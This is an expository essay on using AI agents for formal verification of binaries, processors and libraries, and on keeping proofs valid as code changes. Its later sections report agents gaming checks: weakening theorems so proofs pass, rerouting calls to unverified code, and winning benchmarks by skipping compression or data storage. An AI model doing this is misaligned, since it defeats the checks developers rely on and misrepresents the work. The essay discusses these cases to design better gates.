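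A library can satisfy the crash theorems and still return the wrong answer on every input. The theorems cover only the code that the fuzz tests reach, and the model omits multithreaded programs, libraries linked at run time, and faulty hardware. Anthropic points out that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a larger C library, so the compiled code in the proofs differs from the code on most people's machines.

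### Moving to common processors

Six weeks of work by the security company Zellic and its partner V12 give some idea of how much effort that move takes. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean model of 64-bit x86 programs under Linux and a proof about every run of one program linked against glibc.

Much of the extra work comes from code that runs before the program itself. For simple C programs, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions during start-up as musl does on RISC-V. The start-up code calls `strcmp`, which compares two strings. Compiled for RISC-V, musl's version has 14 instructions, four of which are branches. The version glibc selected for Zellic's processor is hand-optimised assembly with 316 instructions, 45 of which are jumps.

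The theorem's limits reflect some of the difficulty. It allows the program to get stuck or crash during start-up, and guarantees a specified ending only for runs that get past start-up. It also assumes one particular model of processor.

Leip separates the work a project does once from the work it repeats for each program. Every later program can reuse the proof checker, the model of the processor, and much of the proof machinery, but each still needs its own statement and proof. The first proof on a new platform is therefore a poor guide to how much work later ones will take.

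Google DeepMind has done similar work for ARM. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, from its unmodified machine code. One property is forward secrecy, which protects earlier messages if somebody steals a key. Autonomous agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, or one line for every 250 or so of proof. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

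### A processor with several cores

*Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor* (Lee and Kang, 2026) gives the clearest account of how people and agents can divide this work. The paper is about a processor design, but its proof is in Rocq, and Claude and Codex agents wrote most of it.

Modern processors execute instructions out of order to save time, and the effects become visible when there are several cores. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are both 0. One core writes 1 to $x$ and then 1 to $y$, while another reads $y$ and then $x$. The second core can read $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, as if the writes had happened in the opposite order, because it may have carried out its read of $x$ first. The processor's instruction set architecture (ISA), the official description of what its instructions do, permits this result. If $x$ and $y$ are the same location, the ISA forbids it, and the processor has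 to detect the early read and discard it.

The theorem is that the design never produces a result that the ISA model forbids, for any program and any number of cores. The proof does not cover the memory caches, and the design omits some optimisations found in commercial processors.

Lee and Kang sketched the intended result of each task and refined the plan with an agent before work began. Stronger models planned the work, and cheaper ones wrote the proofs. As in CryptoProver, agents could change invariants and helper lemmas freely but needed the researchers' approval to change the agreed design or specifications.

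In one task, an agent adapted an existing ISA model by adding a program counter and instruction decoding. The researchers explained the design, wrote out one instruction as an example, and asked the agent to copy the original source next to each definition it changed. They then compared about 500 lines of generated definitions with the original by hand.

The agents also improved the specifications. The full proof passes through several intermediate descriptions of a core, and the researchers had simplified one by leaving out a stage in which a read waits to go to memory. An agent noticed that this lost information about the order of reads. It gave examples of behaviour that the next description forbids, and correctly proposed restoring the stage.

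In another case, the agent made the mistake while adding atomic instructions to the ISA model. These instructions read and change a memory location in one indivisible step. In the agent's version, the new value always reached memory after the core's earlier writes, but the real design can make it visible while an earlier write to another location is still waiting. The researchers suggested a rule from elsewhere in the model that lets a core promise a write in advance and fulfil the promise later, and the agent adapted that rule.

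Both mistakes made the theorem false, so the proof would have failed until somebody corrected them. An ISA model that allowed too much would instead have made the proof easier, so people had to read the 500 lines.

### The published figures side by side

The table gives the main published figures in their original units.

| Project | What the proofs establish | Reported size or price | Why the figure needs care |
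|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel, 2009 | Functional correctness of a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C | About 20 person-years | Roughly nine of those years went into tools, libraries and frameworks |
| curve25519-dalek with CryptoProver | The code meets its public contracts | $467 and 11.4 hours | People had already written the contracts and a trusted library |
| SSH, ML-KEM and FrodoKEM in Ada/SPARK | Absence of run-time errors | €150 and about 16 hours of supervision | The price includes writing the code, but two of the modules had defects that the proofs missed |
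| RISC-V interpreter in Rocq | Theorems that the agents chose | 21 million tokens, under 30 minutes | Nobody's time for reviewing the theorems is included |
| 123 libraries on RISC-V | No crash on inputs under 64 MB, for 239 entry points | 180 million lines of Rocq | Existing fuzz tests supplied the specifications |
| Signal on ARM | Security properties of the protocol's machine code | 6.5 million lines of Lean | People must trust a further 26,000 lines |
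| Multiprocessor design | The design does only what the ISA model allows | About 500 lines of definitions reviewed in one task | The researchers also designed the processor and guided the agents |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A theorem of mathematics | Six billion output tokens, 11 days | The statement and a human proof already existed |

Ranking projects by cost per line of code would mean very little, because they may prove different properties. For a 20-line sorting function, a project can prove that the function never reads out of bounds, or that its output is an ordered permutation of its input. The first property is usually cheaper to prove, so its cost per line is lower, but a function that returns its input unsorted would satisfy it too. This is partly why the Ada/SPARK modules look cheap beside seL4.

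Lines of proof are an even worse unit. The Fermat proof took about 460 output tokens per line and the RISC-V interpreter about 11,000 tokens per line, though the interpreter was surely not the harder problem. The Fermat total counts only output, while the interpreter total may include everything the agents read. Long proofs also contain waste. About 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the Fermat proof came from early attempts that failed.

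A fairer comparison keeps the theorem the same and changes only one thing, such as the model. CryptoProver's two runs on the same task come close to this. Claude Fable 5 cost a little over half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and took less than a fifth of the time, but each model was run only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

### Which costs are falling

Proofs are quickly becoming easier to write. A talk published by Lean (2026) quotes Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt at Microsoft, as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

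Supervision is shrinking too, but less evenly. In the Fermat project, the only human mathematical input was occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon, but the agents had a published proof to follow. The same Lean talk describes a project that verified the Move language's borrow checker, which checks how programs use references to data. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. Lee and Kang used much newer models and still had to step in over the atomic instructions, so it seems too early to assume that original work needs no supervision.

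*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes verifying widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines as a realistic goal for available or emerging tools, and verifying projects of over a million lines as a high-risk bet. It also warns that organisations may not adopt verified code even when it exists, and that this inertia is likely to persist for some time. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* reports that developers had to translate earlier verified cryptography into C or assembly before other projects could use it. Some adopters then kept their own unverified code for choosing between implementations. The SymCrypt team instead verifies Rust code written by its engineers and plans to ship it directly.

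Of all the work needed to obtain a proof, deciding what to prove is the part that better models reduce least. Keles observes that people used to ask how to prove something about a program and now ask what they can prove about it. Tolmach and Klaus likewise argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Other recent projects divide the work accordingly. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified proof checker for programs that users load into the Linux kernel. The researchers set the goals and the design and worked out which theorems to prove, and Claude Code and Gemini then helped develop the checker and its proofs.

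Models can draft specifications, and the drafts will improve. This saves the work of writing them, but somebody still has to check each draft against the project's requirements. A fluent draft with one missing condition can take longer to judge than a clumsy one.

A project can reduce the work of obtaining a proof by choosing properties that somebody has already stated. Anthropic and Theorem took theirs from fuzz tests and a published standard. Nethermind makes a similar point about circuits and virtual machines, which have explicit boundaries and fairly stable specifications. A company's rules for discounts or refunds have neither, so people must first meet to agree on what the code should do, which takes more work than the agent's proof.

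Suppose a careful reader gets through 200 lines of formal definitions an hour, which is again an invented figure. The 500 lines that Lee and Kang checked would take two and a half hours. The 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs would take 130 hours, or $13,000 at the hourly rate used earlier. The next program for the same processor can reuse the processor model, so its readers can skip that part, but they will still have to read all of the program's security properties.

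## Keeping proofs valid as the code changes

A proof gate checks every edit as well as the first version, so developers must keep working on proofs for as long as the code changes. Some of that work is unavoidable, because new behaviour needs a new proof. The rest is repairing proofs that stop passing even though the code is still correct.

### One change to a shared function

Suppose a library contains the averaging function from earlier under the name `midpoint`. It requires $a \le b$ and guarantees $a \le r \le b$. A binary search calls it to pick the next element, and a scheduling module calls the binary search. An agent now replaces the body of `midpoint`:

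```
r = (a and b) + (a xor b) / 2
```

Here "and" keeps the bits that both numbers have, and "xor" keeps the bits that only one of them has. A sum counts each shared bit twice and every other bit once, so

$$a + b = 2\,(a \text{ and } b) + (a \text{ xor } b).$$

Halving both sides and rounding down gives the same average as before. For $a = 3$ and $b = 5$ the new code computes $1 + 6/2 = 4$.

The code is correct, but the old proof was about $b - a$, which no longer appears in the code. The new obligation mixes bitwise operations with integer arithmetic, a combination that solvers often handle badly. The agent will probably have to state the identity above as a lemma and prove it separately.

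The binary search needs no new proof. When the verifier checked it, it used only the contract of `midpoint`, and the contract is the same. Other edits reach further:

| Edit to `midpoint` | Proofs to recheck | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| New body, same contract | `midpoint` | The proof of the new body |
| The guarantee $r \le b$ disappears | `midpoint` and its direct callers | The binary search can no longer show that its index is in range |
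| The precondition becomes $a < b$ | `midpoint` and its direct callers | Any caller that might pass two equal numbers |
| The contract also guarantees $r = \lfloor (a+b)/2 \rfloor$ | `midpoint` and its direct callers | The proof for `midpoint`, and possibly a caller's proof if the extra fact sends the solver off course |

The scheduling module needs rechecking only if the contract of the binary search changes too. The effects of an edit therefore stop at the first unchanged contract. But if somebody changes a shared definition, such as what "sorted" means, the project has to recheck every proof that relies on it.

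A gate can avoid repeating work by storing each accepted result with a hash of all its inputs, including the contracts of called functions, the prover's version and its options. If the hash left out the contracts, the gate would reuse the old result for the binary search even after $r \le b$ had been removed from a called function's contract. An occasional full check without the cache guards against such mistakes, but it can be slow. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of 3.2 million lines of formalised mathematics that takes an hour to build from scratch, using 14 hours of processor time.

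### Refactorings that break Lean proofs

Proofs in Lean often refer to the body of a function directly, so harmless edits can break them. Mandiga and Li (2026) tested this in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* They refactored 185 small programs mechanically, proved in Lean that each new version was equivalent to the old one, and reran the original proofs unchanged. When the refactoring moved the whole body into a helper function, only 2.2% of the human reference proofs still worked, as did between 10% and 25% of the proofs by three specialised models.

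The proofs usually failed because they had Lean replace the function with its definition and then worked on the result, which was now only a call to the helper. A predefined edit that added the helper's name to an existing step repaired 109 of the 139 failures it could apply to.

Some proofs began by stating that the function equals its original body, which Lean can confirm by computation. Such proofs survived restructuring in all six tasks where they occurred, while other kinds survived in only six of 31. But the proofs that stated the original body failed in all three tasks where the edit changed the body itself, for example by swapping two operands. The more common style, which simplifies the definition automatically, survived such edits in 17 of 19 tasks. A project therefore can't keep all its proofs valid by requiring one style. The programs were short and the models small, so the exact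 rates may not hold for current agents working on larger code.

In Dafny or Verus, extracting a helper can also break a proof if the agent doesn't write a contract for the helper, because the verifier loses facts that the original proof used.

### Solver instability

An SMT solver can also fail after an edit irrelevant to the proof, because changing the order of the formulas or the names in them can alter its search.

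*Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) measured proof instability in 17,043 solver queries from six verified projects. For each query, it generated variants with the same meaning by shuffling the assertions, renaming symbols or changing the solver's random seed. It counted a query as unstable if the solver proved between roughly 5% and 95% of the variants. With the newest version of the Z3 solver at the time, 2.6% of all queries were unstable, and 5.0% were unstable in the worst project.

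Even a small share can hold up a gate that requires every proof to pass. Suppose an edit disturbs 20 unstable queries, each with only a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64 .$$

Upgrading the solver can make stable queries unstable, as happened to 285 queries between two Z3 releases. Zhou and colleagues searched the 1,453 commits between those releases and traced 192 of the queries to two small commits, both of which affected the order of the parts of a formula. Z3's developers had found the same two commits and have since merged a fix. Raising the time limit from 60 to 150 seconds hardly reduced the share of unstable queries.

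In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) ran 60,000 variants of queries from model checkers, symbolic execution tools and a solver competition. Up to 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the source and the solver. Among hard queries from model checkers, 29% were unstable with Z3. Queries that took longer tended to vary more, so a project's most difficult proofs are probably the most fragile. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports that Verus programs tend to be more stable than those of similar tools, so these rates may not apply to Verus.

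Much of the problem may be fixable. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues) attributes 78% of the instability in existing query sets to irrelevant facts that the verifier passes to the solver, and presents a filter to remove them. *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues) conjectures that the cause is often an ordinary engineering fault in the tools rather than a theoretical limit, and the two Z3 commits fit that view.

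For now, a project should pin the solver's version and upgrade it in a separate change. Switching to a different solver would be harder. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones et al., 2026) compared solvers on queries from projects that developers had already verified with Z3, so Z3 proved nearly all of them. The solver cvc5 proved 95.3% of a held-out set of Verus queries within a minute, but only 54.9% of the queries from F\*, another verification language.

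A gate can also retry a failed query with different seeds. If the solver is sound, one success is a proof, no matter how many attempts failed before it. This differs from retrying an unreliable test until it passes, which is bad practice because the failures may be real. If each seed succeeds half the time, five tries find a proof in about 97% of cases. But the fragile proof then stays in the repository and may fail again after the next edit, so it is better to test new proofs on shuffled variants before accepting them. Changing only the seed misses much of the instability that shuffling exposes.

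### Agents that repair proofs

Agents are well suited to repairing broken proofs because the prover identifies what broke and checks the repair. The largest record of such repairs comes from Lean Pool, where every upgrade of Lean and its mathematical library can break proofs. *Lean Refactor* (2026) reports that weekly releases often rename declarations and that models' training data end before the newest releases, so an agent may use names that no longer exist.

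Each of six upgrades stopped between 2% and 75% of Lean Pool's projects from compiling. The latest broke 97 of 191 projects, and agents completed 95 of the 97 repair jobs. Ilin adds that the repaired projects needed further work before the whole archive passed its checks. These repairs adapted old proofs to a new library, which is easier than proving that changed code still works.

The xv6 project provides better evidence for software. Its theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so even a small source edit can change many of the instructions in the proof. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports that an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours after each source change and recompilation. The development has 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or about 240 per line of source. Few projects could maintain that by hand,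 but several hours is still a long wait for a check that must pass before a merge.

Two projects with verified compilers also suggest that agents can manage large changes. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that fixes bugs in a compiler and then automatically updates the affected correctness proofs. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), parallel agents moved the verified compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks, rebuilding 4,908 interdependent proof obligations. Although the agents had a finished proof to follow, the port went far beyond what models can do in one attempt. The paper cites a benchmark in which GPT-5.5 translated only 36 of 696 proofs between proof assistants on the first try.

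As of February 2026, people still did most of the proof development for the seL4 kernel, and each change to the kernel added more maintenance, according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026).

An agent can also make a broken proof pass by weakening the theorem, so *CAPRI* (2026), a repair system for Isabelle, checks each repair against a list of protected text. The risk grows over many repairs. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a project about two water tanks. The project began with nine files of definitions and theorem statements. After a long series of edits with ChatGPT's help, Isabelle accepted the result, but it no longer fully matched the original task. This can happen when a gate compares each change only with the previous commit, so the gate should compare the theorem with the last version that a person approved.

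### Proofs in continuous integration at Amazon

Amazon has run proofs on every change to s2n, its implementation of the TLS protocol, since November 2016. By 2018 the project had replayed the proofs 956 times and had to update them by hand only three times, each time before reviewers had finished reviewing the code. Many of the 956 changes did not touch verified code, so the ratio somewhat overstates how well the proofs withstand code changes.

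The design of the proofs explains most of the result. The proofs tied each C function to a specification with a similar structure and left the details to automatic solvers, so an edit inside a function often needed no new proof text. Changes to a function's arguments or to shared data structures did need new proof text. *Formal Methods at Scale* (Dodds, Launchbury and Magill) says that production use requires proofs that can rerun automatically, which takes careful design at the start.

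The s2n team accepted weaker guarantees to keep checking fast. The proofs for HMAC, an algorithm that authenticates messages, took ten minutes on average to check, but they covered only a sample of message sizes and assumed that the underlying hash functions were correct. The team kept the mathematical proof that HMAC is secure out of continuous integration because it has to run again only if the specification changes.

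AWS-LC, a later Amazon library, has a stricter rule. *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto* (Peng, 2024) reports that every change must pass all the proofs, which take about 30 minutes to run. In 2023, around 16 of 616 pull requests were proof fixes. That is a modest burden, but specialists had designed the proofs, which covered only selected algorithms, some of them only for particular processors.

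Specialists need not write every specification. Tautschnig and Tuttle describe four years of model checking at Amazon and found that ordinary developers were increasingly writing their own. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), Microsoft has tried a lighter approach for its Confidential Consortium Framework, using continuous integration to link a TLA+ specification to the C++ code, and this uncovered six subtle bugs.

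### Provable code and code outside the gate

Proofs are easier to maintain if developers restrict how they write the code. The security monitor Komodo has two versions, one written in Dafny and one in a framework that requires a fixed bound on every loop and recursion, which keeps the solver's problems decidable. In the Mariposa measurements, 4.27% of the Dafny version's queries were unstable, compared with 0.52% for the restricted version. The Dafny figure excludes a feature that the restricted version lacks, but other differences between the two may explain part of the gap. Many programs also can't put a fixed bound on every loop.

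vWasm, a verified compiler, had almost no instability without that restriction. Its developers switched off the solver's support for multiplying variables, used few quantifiers and gave the solver only the lemmas it needed. Zhou and colleagues doubt that many projects could do so much manual work. An agent might do it with less human effort, but somebody has to put the rules in its instructions or enforce them.

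In 29 interviews for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), 12 interviewees raised proof maintenance as an open problem, and five reported rewriting code to make it verifiable. One interviewee called verifying a whole code base intractable at the time. A project can limit this work by requiring proofs only for its critical modules, but nothing then ensures that unverified callers meet the modules' contracts. These modules should therefore check their preconditions at run time wherever unverified code can call them.

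Urgent fixes need a procedure too, because a security patch can't always wait several hours for a proof. If a recent change caused the problem, the project can restore the last proved version, which needs no exemption. Otherwise a person, never the agent, should approve a temporary exemption that names the unproved functions and sets a date for the missing proofs. Until those proofs are done, proofs about the functions' callers assume that the functions meet their specifications. For a function like `midpoint`, the program can check the postcondition at run time with two comparisons and stop if it fails.

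### Gates that weaken

Suppose the agent leaves `midpoint` alone, adds an unverified `fast_midpoint` in another directory, and switches the binary search's unverified callers to a new search that uses it. The old proofs still pass, but the program no longer runs the code they cover, so a smaller share of the running program is verified. Moving a function out of a gated directory also reduces that share.

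*Bounded Loops* gives an example from a gate without a theorem prover. The gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from its own list of known references. A made-up case from an unknown series of law reports didn't match the pattern, so the gate never checked it.

After repairing the faulty gates in their collection, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj tested them on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, and the gates accepted none. They then froze the gates and introduced new kinds of damage, and the gates wrongly accepted 23.3% of the newly damaged work. The experiment didn't follow a repository over time, but it shows that a perfect score on familiar faults is little evidence of how gates will handle the new kinds of faults that new code brings.

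The s2n team guarded well against this by keeping a set of patches with each proof. The patches introduced realistic mistakes into the code, and the team checked that the proof then failed. It also tracked how many lines of code the proofs analysed. A project that uses agents should regularly add patches with new mistakes, and investigate whenever the proofs cover a smaller share of the running code than before.

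### Optimising code under a proof

De Moura argues that a proof gate can also speed up development. Agents can try bold optimisations that an engineer might avoid for fear of breaking the code, because the gate rejects any that violate the contract. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of lean-zip, which agents optimised while Lean rechecked its proof after each change. A Rust implementation needed 5.77 seconds to compress a 212 MB test set and lean-zip needed only 4.57, but other libraries were faster still and lean-zip used more memory.

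Human-written code in AWS-LC supports the argument. Peng credits verification with "fearless performance optimization" and reports that a verified library of low-level arithmetic raised the rate of one elliptic-curve operation from 6,497 to 12,868 per second. The figures show that verified code can be very fast, but the gain came from hand-tuned assembly, so it's unclear how much of it the engineers would have achieved without proofs.

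The gate rejects only code that violates the contract. An agent could satisfy lean-zip's round-trip theorem, for example, and win a speed benchmark by not compressing at all. Lorica mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The change passed every test, and a proof would have prevented it only if the contract required storage.

The gate can also reject good optimisations. The bitwise version of `midpoint` is correct, but an agent that couldn't prove this would have to discard it. Each attempt can also need a new proof, so the harness should run the benchmark first and look for proofs only of the versions that are faster.

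The argument is strongest when the old code serves as the specification for the new:

$$\forall x.\;\; \text{pre}(x) \Rightarrow \text{fast}(x) = \text{slow}(x).$$

An agent could speed up `midpoint` by returning $a$, which the function's loose contract allows. The binary search would still return correct answers, but it would move through the list one element at a time. Requiring the new `midpoint` to return the same result as the old one rules this out. This requirement does not limit memory use or prevent timing leaks, so those need their own proofs or measurements.
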